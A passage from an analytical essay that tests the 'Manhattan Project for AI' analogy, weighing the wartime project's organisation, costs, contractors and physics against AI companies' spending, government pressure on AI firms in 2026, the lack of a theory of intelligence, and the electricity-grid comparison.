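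The test ban is the closest of these to the subject, and it was a limited success. It reduced fallout but let both superpowers keep developing weapons, which they did. Fear may have contributed more to the ban than Hecht suggests, because it came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The people most frightened that time included the leaders who could sign a treaty. This suggests that warnings about AI might do more good with a small number of officials and executives than with the public.

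Hecht had trouble imagining a direct parallel for AI, because it isn't obvious what would replace a chatbot the way underground nuclear tests replaced atmospheric ones. He thought the best strategy might be to seek moderate changes that reduce the worst effects, and he urged critics to describe how limits on AI would make people's lives better.

The political scientist John Mark Hansen is more hopeful about what scientists can achieve by speaking out. His Atlantic essay, reposted by Portside, draws on Alice Kimball Smith's 1965 history of the scientists' movement, *A Peril and a Hope*. He concludes from the debates at the project's Chicago laboratory that nobody can undo a discovery but people can regulate its effects. The Chicago scientists wanted to show Japan the bomb's power before using it, free science from official secrecy, and prevent an arms race. They failed to get the demonstration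 or stop the arms race. Hansen and Hecht agree that regulation is possible, but Hecht's account of how it happens fits that record better, because the scientists had arguments but no substitute to offer governments that wanted the weapon.

### The Cold War as a case for AI arms control

In his paper of 2 June 2026, Ferguson relies mainly on the nuclear standoff of the late 1950s and early 1960s and makes little use of the Manhattan Project itself. Henry Kissinger argued in 1957 that a threat of all-out nuclear war was too suicidal to be credible, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 nearly proved how dangerous such threats were. The United States and the Soviet Union later agreed to limit nuclear tests, the spread of the weapons and eventually their own arsenals. Ferguson wants the United States and China to reach that stage without first going through their own version of the Cuban missile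 crisis.

Ferguson's fear centres on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found serious flaws in widely used software, one of them 27 years old. Anthropic estimated that others would match it within 6 to 18 months. Ferguson reasons that until then China has grounds to fear an American cyberattack it can't answer, and might act first. Its most likely target would be Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. China might try to take control there without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties. Ferguson proposes that the two countries, which between them control advanced AI, create a non-proliferation regime for models as capable as Mythos.

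Ferguson calls the analogy with nuclear fission "admittedly imperfect", and he only partly addresses one difficulty with it. He likens the present both to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb, and to the eve of the Cuban crisis, when both sides had large arsenals. Those situations led to different behaviour. While the Soviet Union was behind, it hurried to build its own bomb and, as he says himself, wasn't ready to discuss limits until it had caught up. He argues that China should negotiate now because it is behind and vulnerable. That may be good advice, but the Soviet precedent suggests that the weaker side will refuse it. The American lead in AI is also much shorter than the four-year nuclear monopoly, and the lower end of Anthropic's range had passed by the autumn of 2026.

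However, the argument depends on AI being dangerous enough that two rivals would both gain from restraint, not on a close likeness to the Manhattan Project, and Ferguson uses Mythos to make a reasonable case for that danger. Tooze's complaint about consoling history is also a weak objection. Ferguson does rely on the Cold War having ended without a nuclear war, but he treats that outcome as something governments must work for, and he believes a crisis over Taiwan is closer than most experts assume.

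Ferguson also uses nuclear history to argue that destructive uses of a technology may outpace beneficial ones. The first bomb came in 1945 and the first nuclear power station in 1951, and the world now has about 12,300 warheads but only 436 working reactors. The dates are better evidence than the totals, because one reactor can supply a large city for decades, so comparing the two counts is a poor measure of which use of fission has mattered more. But with AI, the civilian products came early and have spread widely.

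Ferguson abandons the nuclear comparison when he discusses how the work is organised. He likens the five or so leading American AI companies to the five families in *The Godfather*, fighting over a new and enormous market, and says a government regulator could restrain them no better than the FBI restrained the Mafia in the 1950s. General Groves had no such rivals inside the United States. Ferguson's remedy is a binding agreement among the companies to stop releasing ever more powerful models to the public. The Manhattan Project needed no such agreement because the Army had a monopoly on the work.

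Hecht comes closer to comparing organisation when he endorses Goldberg's point about competitors, but he is describing the builders' motives and does not discuss budgets, staff or methods. Of the three, only Ferguson names a possible leader for a new Manhattan Project. He writes that the most gifted of the AI pioneers "might have been the J. Robert Oppenheimer" of such a project, evidently meaning Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, who in Ferguson's telling sold the company cheaply to Google and lost his independence.

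## Can competing private companies be compared with one state programme?

The AI companies that Ferguson likens to Mafia families answer to founders, shareholders and lenders, whereas General Groves answered to the secretary of war and the president. But private companies also built and ran most of the Manhattan Project, which makes the contrast less sharp.

### Who built the bomb factories

When the Army took over in 1942, its Corps of Engineers set up a new district to run the work. The Corps names its districts after places, so it named this one after Manhattan, where the district had its first office on Broadway, close to Columbia University and some of the main contractors. Groves later kept the name for what Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, calls its "cryptic banality".

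The Army chose the sites, placed the contracts and paid the bills. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, while Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran the largest uranium plants at Oak Ridge. Most of the scientists came from universities, and the University of California managed Los Alamos under contract.

DuPont was still reluctant to take the job in November 1942, according to the Nuclear Museum, so Groves told its managers that the president wanted the bomb and that it might affect the outcome of the war. Crawford Greenewalt, who later became the company's president, recalled that it then became "a question of patriotic duty". Critics had called DuPont a war profiteer for making gunpowder in the First World War, and the company did not want to be called one again. It therefore insisted on a fee of one dollar on top of its costs and on the government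 owning all the patents, according to the museum.

The government paid DuPont the dollar soon after Japan's defeat, before the contract had run its full term, and its auditors then asked for 33 cents back. Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example* quotes Groves's account from his memoirs.

DuPont's one-dollar fee was unusual. Tennessee Eastman was reimbursed for its costs and paid a fixed monthly fee, a common wartime arrangement. Under either contract, the government carried the financial risk and owned the product. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reports that DuPont accepted its Hanford terms again for a later atomic plant, and that its president again said the company had not wanted the work.

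A once-secret personnel report that Wellerstein found shows that the project went from existing mostly on paper to a peak workforce of about 125,000 in only 22 months. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand people at most and is barely visible on the report's graph. Many workers left and were replaced, so Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb during the war, or one American in 250. The estimate is rough because he applied one average turnover rate to the whole project, and some of the people he counted may have been hired twice.

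Military command also had limited control over the project's workers. About 20% of Hanford's construction workers left in an average month, and three resigned for every one the managers dismissed. Many gave illness as the reason, and others had found another job.

Vannevar Bush's guess of $400 million was not the first estimate. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a report for Congress, gives the original figure as about $148 million. Actual spending reached $1.9 billion by the end of 1945 and $2.2 billion by the end of 1946, which is why most writers say $2 billion. In Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the breakdown to the end of 1945 matches the figures in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*:

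| Site or purpose | Cost in 1945 dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (enriched uranium) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
| Raw materials, mostly uranium | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |

K-25, a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, cost nearly seven times as much as Los Alamos. Almost three-quarters of the project's money went on building and equipping plants rather than running them. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had said that nobody could make a bomb without turning the whole country into a factory. He later reportedly told a colleague at Los Alamos, "You have done just that." Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb", and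 deplored his colleagues' habit of pretending they had done the job with their own hands.

Wellerstein calls the partnership between the military, civilian officials, industrial contractors and academic scientists "a true military-industrial complex before we had a term for it". He concludes that the project was mainly engineering and construction. This supports the AI executives' comparison in one respect, because their companies' vast spending on buildings, machinery and electricity has much in common with the spending at Oak Ridge.

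The wartime contractors could also rely on powers that no AI company has. According to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*, the government told about 1,500 people around Hanford in early 1943 that it had acquired their land under its war powers. Berg and Ho (2025) point out in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that the project could also use a top priority rating to get its orders filled before other people's. An AI company that meets local opposition to a data centre has to persuade the town or build somewhere else.

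Groves also knew he would have money for as long as the White House backed him. That let him put hundreds of millions of dollars into unproven processes, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. AI companies take comparable gambles, but they have to keep investors willing to fund them.

### One employer or several

Two of the five differences Martin and Halina identify between AI and the bomb project concern organisation, and one of these is the concentration of experts. During the 1930s, many of the physicists who had developed the new nuclear science fled Central Europe for the United States, where they joined a young and energetic generation of Americans. When the country entered the war, the government could recruit almost everyone with relevant talent for a single goal.

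AI researchers, by contrast, work in a profit-driven industry, and Martin and Halina wrote that "by no means are they all bending to the same oars". They doubted that a modern state had the clout to bring these researchers together, and suspected that many people who call for a Manhattan Project for AI would be aghast if the government took experts from their jobs and shut them away in a remote laboratory.

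The leading researchers still work for rival companies, which keep their best methods secret from one another and build separate data centres.

Groves also managed competition, but it was between methods. He built plants for three ways of enriching uranium at Oak Ridge while Hanford made plutonium, because nobody could be sure which would succeed. By 1945 the Army was running the three uranium plants in sequence to enrich the material in stages. It could do this because it owned them all, whereas OpenAI has no reason to give Anthropic a partly trained model to finish.

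Berg and Ho, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that combining America's divided computing resources would give the largest AI project four or five times as much computing power and advance the growth of AI training by about a year. They did not try to measure the benefits of competition, including the chance that one company finds a method its rivals have dismissed.

They also define a real Manhattan Project for AI. The US government would start it and consolidate the private sector's computing resources, and total investment would reach a share of national output similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak. By 2026 the companies had met the spending condition, but the government had neither started such a project nor consolidated their computing resources.

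### The sum that changed

The other organisational difference Martin and Halina identified was the Manhattan Project's unmatched funding, but this difference no longer holds. They converted the project's $2 billion to about $30 billion in 2019 prices. They argued that only "the single-minded devotion of a wealthy state" could secure that much for one technical project, and probably only in wartime. Congress, they noted, had cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, in 1993 when its cost reached just $12 billion. They thought the world might invest as much in AI as the United States had in the bomb, but over several decades.

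Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). At $30 billion each, that is nearly 14 Manhattan Projects in a year. The four companies planned to spend $725 billion in 2026. In November, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) still put the expected total at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level two years earlier.

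The first calculation is slightly unfair because it divides 2025 dollars by 2019 dollars. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at roughly $36 billion in today's prices. By that measure, the four companies spent 11 times as much in 2025 and planned to spend 20 times as much in 2026. The 2025 total is a little uncertain. The Decoder's *Big tech's AI spending balloons to $725 billion this year* (2026) also gives it as $410 billion, but its figures for the individual companies add up to $360 billion, which would be 10 times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

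Historians and analysts disagree about how to convert wartime dollars. Stine used a price index for the whole economy and got $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Wellerstein used a measure based on the cost of production-line labour, since most of the work was construction, and got $30 billion in 2012 dollars. He had already objected to using consumer prices in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011), because "atomic bombs are not really consumer goods". The choice affects the exact cost, but Martin and Halina's claim is wrong either way. Even if the true figure were double TechRadar's, the four companies' planned spending for 2026 would still pay for ten Manhattan Projects.

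Converting the cost to today's prices also reveals little about how large an effort the country was making, because the American economy was much smaller in 1944. Stine calculates that the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US output in its most expensive year. Berg and Ho estimate that the same share today would be about $122 billion. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 is six times that.

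Some of the companies' money goes abroad, however, so investment inside the United States is a better measure. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, such investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US output in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. That is three and a half times the Manhattan Project's peak share, and a fairer comparison than the figure of 20 times for judging how much of a nation's resources each effort absorbed. The 1.4% is also an estimate. Epoch AI attributes to AI any spending on computers above the 2015 to 2022 trend, which may include some ordinary business equipment.

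Not all of the companies' capital spending is for AI, either. In December 2025, forecasters expected the four companies and Oracle to spend over $600 billion in 2026, about 75% of it directly tied to AI, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025). If the same share applies to the $725 billion, about $544 billion is for AI, the equivalent of 15 Manhattan Projects. Higher prices also account for part of the increase. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of its budget to more expensive memory chips, Tom's Hardware reported. However, capital spending excludes most salaries and electricity bills, which the Manhattan Project's $2 billion included.

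The most serious objection is that four companies' budgets are not one project. Martin and Halina made the same point about the many national AI strategies of 2019, and they stressed that the wartime money went to a single well-coordinated effort. But even individual companies have now closed the funding gap. Meta planned to spend the least of the four in 2026, up to $145 billion. If three-quarters of that is for AI, Meta alone would spend in one year about three times what the whole Manhattan Project cost. Its data centres also serve its advertising business and social networks, so one could still argue that this is not a single project in the wartime sense.

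Martin and Halina were right to doubt that a peacetime government would commit so much to AI, but they did not expect companies to do it instead. Altman's 2019 ambition to match the scale of the Manhattan Project now looks modest by the industry's standards, at least in spending, although OpenAI is not one of the four companies in the calculation.

### Tooze on profit and the cost of stopping

Tooze considers the source of the money more important than the amount. In his Financial Times column, he describes the Manhattan Project as a model of state-run industrial policy that opened an era of government-funded research at large universities. He argues that AI grew up in the private sector, out of the commercial and technical logic behind search engines and advertising. By then, companies had taken over much of the research spending that governments used to do. Technology companies first paid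 for AI from their own plentiful cash, then turned to Wall Street for more as they raced towards AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.

In his newsletter, Tooze says that "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" now fuel world-threatening technology. He contrasts this with the "ascetic bombmakers" of Los Alamos, who wrestled with their consciences.

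Private competition also affects whether people trust warnings about a technology. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential dangers and asked for regulation, people immediately suspected them of wanting rules that would protect their own companies. A Manhattan Project scientist who warned about the bomb might have been wrong, but owned no shares that would rise in value if the government agreed.

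Tooze also passes on a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a huge stock market crash. The colleague, Esteban Actis, had made a stronger claim on X, that halting the project in 1942 would not have affected the American economy but halting the AI boom in 2026 would bring it down. Actis concluded that nobody has an incentive to slow down.

The part about the war is convincing. The bomb accounted for a little under 1% of US spending on the war, and investors could not invest in a secret project. General Kenneth Nichols, who administered the project under Groves, said in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview* that it normally held enough money to cover its commitments "plus what it would cost to stop", and that at first it never asked for enough to finish. Its managers had therefore budgeted for cancellation. An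 AI company that stopped building would still owe its lenders, and its shareholders would have paid for growth that would no longer happen.

The claim about 2026 is harder to judge. Data centres and their equipment make up 1.4% of US output, and since the country imports much of the hardware, a halt would directly reduce output by less than that. Falling share prices would make the damage worse. A stock market crash seems quite likely after a halt, but these figures don't establish the much bigger prediction that the whole economy would collapse.

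Investors can also push companies to slow down. In October 2026, fears about five technology companies' spending plans of up to $828 billion helped to wipe $1 trillion off the Nasdaq 100 share index, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. These investors worried that the companies were building too much. Actis overlooks this pressure, which does not depend on anyone thinking AI is dangerous. It might fail when the danger is greatest, if dangerous systems turn out to be profitable.

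Tooze's description of the finance also needs some qualification. Like Tooze, IEEE ComSoc reported in December 2025 that the biggest companies were borrowing more, but it described their balance sheets as still very strong. "Junk bonds" are bonds issued by borrowers with poor credit, so the term fits other parts of the AI boom better than it fits Microsoft or Alphabet.

Tooze acknowledges that nuclear history also involved profit. He cites a Brookings study that put American spending on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996 at about $5.5 trillion in 1990s dollars. Much of it went to private contractors, who tried to keep Washington alarmed so that the money would keep coming. His contrast with AI is therefore stronger for the wartime project than for the arms race that followed.

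Stine draws a distinction that does not depend on anyone's character. She points out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo produced technology mainly for the government's own use, whereas new technology from federal energy research has to succeed commercially. She was not writing about AI, but AI companies plainly belong with the energy firms because they have to find customers, which DuPont never had to do for its plutonium.

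### Duty, greed and decisions by one person

Gibbons and two other critics of private control over AI are not historians. Theodore Kim is a computer scientist at Yale, and Shelly Lesher is a physicist at the University of Wisconsin-La Crosse.

In their 2023 newspaper piece, Kim and Lesher called AI "the Manhattan Project of greed". They wrote that venture capitalists and hedge fund managers had replaced scientists and generals. They compared the millions of insecurely paid people who label data for AI companies to the thousands of young women who operated the uranium enrichment machines at Oak Ridge. They also argued that the corporate equivalent of a nuclear superpower is a monopoly, and that OpenAI's proposal for an international AI regulator would help create one.

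The wartime companies had mixed motives, so the contrast between duty and greed is too simple. DuPont's managers felt a patriotic duty, but they were also protecting the company's name, and thousands of construction workers quit. AI executives have mixed motives too, since OpenAI began as a non-profit. The evidence about ownership is better than the evidence about motives. DuPont gave up its patents and accepted a fee of one dollar, whereas the owners of an AI company keep its models and could make a fortune from them.

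Kim and Lesher also said that AI had no patriotic imperative. Since 2025, Energy Secretary Wright and others have supplied one by describing AI as a race that the United States must win. The companies still have a profit motive, but they now also have a patriotic reason to do what their investors already wanted.

Gibbons focuses less on executives' motives than on how much they can decide alone. She compares an AI chief releasing a model to a president ordering a nuclear launch, which draws on present-day nuclear command rather than the Manhattan Project. She adds that members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, that most Americans are uncomfortable with one person having such authority, and that some other nuclear states involve more than one person in the decision.

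The wartime contractors bore little resemblance to an AI company. Nobody at DuPont or Union Carbide could decide to release an atomic bomb. The companies made the material and the government took it. In 2023, Kim and Lesher observed that this kind of production was now "under the sole control of non-state actors". By September 2026, when Gibbons published her article, the US government had begun to interfere with that control.

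### How private is AI in late 2026?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Both events followed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework", under which the government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

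Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described the outcome in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The term "de facto licensing" seems to describe the pressure on companies fairly, because a company that has seen a rival lose its best products for 19 days has good reason to treat the government's requests as orders. But a proper licensing system also tells applicants what they must do to pass, and in November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

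The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and that in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in November that the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

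These interventions weaken any claim that AI executives alone decide what to release. But the companies still differ from the Manhattan Project because the government has not taken over funding or directing their work. The government had to coax DuPont into joining the project in 1942 and then paid for everything, whereas private investors have continued to fund Anthropic even as the government has coerced it in 2026.

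The electrical grid, which is Martin and Halina's comparison, is a better precedent for part of this because it began in private hands and came under regulation later. But electricity regulators mainly dealt with a service the public depended on, while the Commerce Department used a power designed to keep sensitive technology from foreign countries. The American government is treating AI as a strategic technology, as it did the bomb, but it is dealing with companies that own what they make and can sue.

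The Pentagon's case also shows what officials would probably want from a contractor. DuPont had handed its patents to the government and let it decide how to use the plutonium. Anthropic wanted to sell the military a product while keeping some conditions on its use. Under the appeals court's reasoning, the control Anthropic had as the product's maker counted against the company.

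## Can a general-purpose technology be compared with a single weapon?

Two more of Martin and Halina's five differences concern the technology itself. They argue that the Manhattan Project began with settled science and a clearly defined problem, and that AI in 2019 had neither. Policy scholars who reject the comparison usually add that AI is a general-purpose technology with many uses across the economy, like electricity, whereas the Manhattan Project made a single kind of weapon.

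### What physicists knew in 1942

An atomic bomb works by a chain reaction. When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the rarer form of uranium, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. Above a certain amount, called the critical mass, the reaction grows with every generation of neutrons.

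Martin and Halina call it a myth that the Manhattan Project was a triumph of nuclear physics. They conclude that the project needed to do "very little nuclear physics" of its own. Physicists had been studying the atom for about half a century by 1942. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in 1932 (Martin and Halina say 1930), and by the end of the decade physicists understood the essentials of fission.

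They are right about the principles. In October 1941 James Chadwick told two visiting American scientists that pure uranium-235, if anyone could produce it, had a 99% chance of exploding, according to a history of the project's measurements by Los Alamos physicist Mark Chadwick (*Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, 2021). The US National Academy of Sciences was almost as confident, calling the bomb "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be".

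But many of the numbers were still missing or wrong. In 1940 Frisch and Peierls had calculated a critical mass of 0.6 kilograms for uranium-235, when the true figure for a bare sphere is 46 kilograms. They had assumed that fast neutrons were about eight times as likely to split a nucleus as they are. When Los Alamos opened in 1943, the uncertainty in important measurements often exceeded 25 to 50%. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021) records that nobody knew how many neutrons plutonium released when it split. (In the title, 25 and 49 are wartime shorthand for uranium-235 and plutonium-239.) Plutonium had been known only since December 1940, and two years later chemists had purified just a couple of millionths of a gram.

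Los Alamos therefore did a good deal of nuclear physics. Its staff took apart four university accelerators and rebuilt them in New Mexico, and by 1945 they had often cut the errors in their measurements to less than 5 to 10%. According to Mark Chadwick, estimates of how much material a bomb would need varied so widely that the scientists swung between depression and elation. The early estimates were close to the final ones, but only because several errors happened to cancel. An official history of the laboratory, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes nuclear studies as the priority during the first half of the wartime work, and assembling a bomb as the priority after that.

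So more physics remained to be done than Martin and Halina suggest. But the physicists knew from theory which quantities they had to measure, and they knew how they would use the results. AI researchers in 2019 knew less about what they needed to find out.

### Three problems engineers could write down

Martin and Halina say the remaining question was complicated but clear. Enough of the right kind of atom in a small enough space will explode, and "then it's just a matter of how you do the packing". They list three technical problems that took most of the money.

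Engineers had to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238. According to the Nuclear Museum, natural uranium contains one atom of uranium-235 for every 139 of uranium-238, and chemical processes can't separate them. Their masses differ by only about 1%. The Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb* describes the two methods that Groves put into production at Oak Ridge. One sent electrically charged uranium through a magnetic field, which bent the path of the lighter atoms more sharply. The other pumped uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules passed through slightly more easily. Each pass through a barrier separated them only slightly, so the plant had to repeat the process thousands of times.

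Plutonium offered a way round this difficulty. In a reactor, uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which is a different element, so chemists can extract it. But when Groves began, nobody had shown that a reactor would work, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago didn't run the first one until December 1942.

The remaining problem was detonation. With uranium, the designers could use a gun that fired one piece into another to make a critical mass. They planned to use one for plutonium too until April 1944, when Emilio Segrè's group at Los Alamos tested the first samples made in a reactor. These contained a second form, plutonium-240, whose nuclei split on their own and released neutrons. Those neutrons would have started the reaction too early, and the bomb would have blown itself apart in a feeble explosion. A gun fast enough to prevent this would have been too long for any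 bomber.

Los Alamos gave up the gun design for a plutonium bomb in July 1944, while the Army was building Hanford to produce the plutonium. The only alternative was implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium drive shock waves inwards, squeezing it until it is dense enough for a runaway chain reaction. Rhodes, in the Nuclear Museum's *“Fat Man” Atomic Bomb*, calls implosion "risky and uncertain". According to the Department of Energy, the laboratory had given implosion low priority because the gun design looked so simple and practical.

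Martin and Halina list the difficulty with plutonium among the known problems, but it appeared halfway through the project and threatened to make Hanford useless. Still, the episode supports their argument more than it damages it. The physicists could say exactly why the gun design would fail and how quickly the plutonium had to come together instead. They changed the method without having to reconsider what they were trying to make.

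### Progress without a theory

AI researchers in 2019 could not have written such a list. Martin and Halina argued that nobody understood the principles behind intelligence in animals or machines, and that a crash programme in such a field would be a much riskier investment than the bomb had been.

They foresaw the reply that AI developers could aim for something less than AGI. Systems that played chess, drove cars or generated cake recipes had clear tests of success, but they were separate projects with separate aims, so no single effort remained that anyone could sensibly compare with the Manhattan Project. AGI was a single grand project, but it lacked a theory.

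Researchers still lack an accepted theory of intelligence, but AI has advanced far without one. By late 2026, AI systems had proved famous open conjectures and often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The choice that Martin and Halina described has also become less clear, because the same model can write software, do mathematics and answer questions about medicine. A company can invest heavily in such a model without deciding whether it counts as AGI.

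Companies were willing to do this partly because performance improved predictably with scale. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI showed that a language model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as its developers increase its size, data and computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power reduced the error by roughly a tenth. Nobody could derive the curve from a theory of intelligence, but companies could use it to estimate what they would gain from a much larger model before paying for it. This gave them some of the guidance that nuclear theory had given Groves.

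Martin and Halina's warning about investment has therefore held up poorly, at least as a prediction about what money could achieve, but their point about understanding has held up better. The curve describes average error across a great deal of text. It doesn't show which abilities a larger model will have or at what size it will become dangerous. The physicists could calculate a threshold, the critical mass, from their equations, but AI developers have no equivalent.

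Campaigners who want to stop the development of superintelligence emphasize this gap. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that a working reactor and a runaway one differ by only about 0.65% in the strength of the chain reaction. This margin is alarmingly small, but Fermi's team had worked out the rules in advance and knew how far they could go. The comparison fairly describes what each group understood, but it doesn't show that AI has a similar threshold. The lack of theory about AI makes that hard to establish either way.

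### How would anyone know that AI had succeeded?

Martin and Halina write that everyone on the Manhattan Project knew they had succeeded after the Trinity test. People did not agree on how they would recognise success in AI. Martin and Halina pointed to research on animal minds, where scientists have argued for years about what counts as general intelligence and which tests would reveal it. Herbert Lin, who studies security policy at Stanford University, similarly rejects the phrase "Manhattan Project" for AI because he can say when the original succeeded but not what success would be for AI.

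The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this argument in 2025 in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil. They sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find fault with each. Some concern AI's effect on the world, such as OpenAI's in 2018, which required systems to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But whether AI does most of this work depends on what employers and governments allow as well as what the system can do. Others concern a system's inner workings, such as whether it really understands cause and effect, which are hard to observe. The most common kind relies on test scores, and a company can train a system to do well on tests without making it very useful.

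Their evidence was the disagreement over OpenAI's o3 model, whereas everyone at the Trinity test agreed that the bomb had gone off. The economist Tyler Cowen thought o3 was AGI, while others saw only a slight improvement.

In 2026, even two founders of the same company use different standards for AGI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses the term to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg also speaks of "Minimal AGI", a lower standard that roughly means an AI can do the kinds of thinking an ordinary person can. Legg could therefore announce success with a system that Hassabis thought still fell short.

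But Hassabis has also proposed something closer to a Trinity test. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Physicists could check the answer. A company that committed to this test beforehand would have a clear end point, although a system might pass and still be unable to do many things that people find easy. So AI projects can have clear goals if someone chooses them, but they lack a goal that everyone recognises as the end.

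Trinity was also a narrower test than it seems, because it tried out only the plutonium design. According to Atomic Archive, Los Alamos was confident enough in the uranium gun design to use it in combat without a full test, so the first one exploded over Hiroshima. Trinity clearly showed that the plutonium design worked, but it could not show whether the bomb would achieve its political purpose. AI Snake Oil treats the quick end of the war as part of what made the bomb a milestone, but historians still dispute how much the bombings contributed to Japan's surrender.

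This matters when the government compares the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project. The mission is supposed to double scientific productivity, but economists could argue for years about whether it had. Officials can keep saying that such a programme is as urgent as the original was in 1944 without ever having to show that it is finished.

### The electrical grid as an alternative

The early history of the electrical grid shows why Martin and Halina prefer it as a comparison. In 1882, Thomas Edison opened a power station that lit a few blocks of New York, and rival firms then fought over whether to supply direct or alternating current. Wisconsin and New York gave state commissions authority over electricity companies in 1907. In the mid-1930s, about nine in ten American farms were still not connected to the grid.

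Electricity changed almost everything, but a historian would struggle to date the change. Martin and Halina called its effects "pervasive, but diffuse" and expected the same of AI. The comparison with electricity also explains why regulation might be piecemeal, since a hospital and a bank use the same technology but need different rules.

*AI Snake Oil* also compares AI to electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect the economy over decades, because companies have to develop products, train workers and reorganise, and governments have to write laws. The speed of adoption is evidence against part of this. According to *AI and the A-bomb*, a policy essay by Klyman and Piliero (2024) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, ChatGPT gained a million users in days and 100 million in months. An electricity company had to run a wire to each house, whereas most of ChatGPT's users already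 had a phone or a computer. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that trying a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a business around one. That seems right, but some of the harm AI might do doesn't require anyone to rebuild a business.

The electricity grid is a particularly poor guide to catastrophic misuse. Someone connected to it can power a laboratory but doesn't learn what to do there. Klyman and Piliero point out that an AI system that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve toxin. An electricity company can cut off a dangerous customer, but a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can't take them back. Users can then cheaply remove the model's safeguards by training it a little further.

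In June 2025, the defence policy scholars Horowitz and Kahn wrote in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that nobody knew whether the risk of AI helping unskilled people to make weapons of mass destruction was real or hypothetical. Some of that doubt may remain for biological and chemical weapons, which require materials and practical skill as well as knowledge. Cyberattacks need far less equipment, and Claude Mythos Preview, the model that alarmed Ferguson, has found serious software flaws, so the danger there is hard to call hypothetical.

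Comparing AI to electricity isn't always reassuring. Bob Latiff, a retired US Air Force major general, was talking about nuclear weapons systems when he said that AI is "like electricity" and is "going to find its way into everything", according to a PC Gamer report on a Wired article. In Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, Lin similarly calls AI "just another way of doing computers" and reasons that since computers can be applied to everything, AI can be applied to everything in weapons. Of the 26 challenges that the Department of Energy set for the Genesis Mission, seven concern nuclear weapons and national security. They include helping to detect radioactive material and speeding up the handover from warhead designers to manufacturers. None involves letting AI decide to launch a weapon, which Lin says nobody is proposing.

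Martin and Halina chose the grid as their comparison for AI because it was mundane. Latiff and Lin also start from AI's wide range of uses, but they conclude that it will end up inside the most dangerous machines ever built.

### Atomic energy also had many uses

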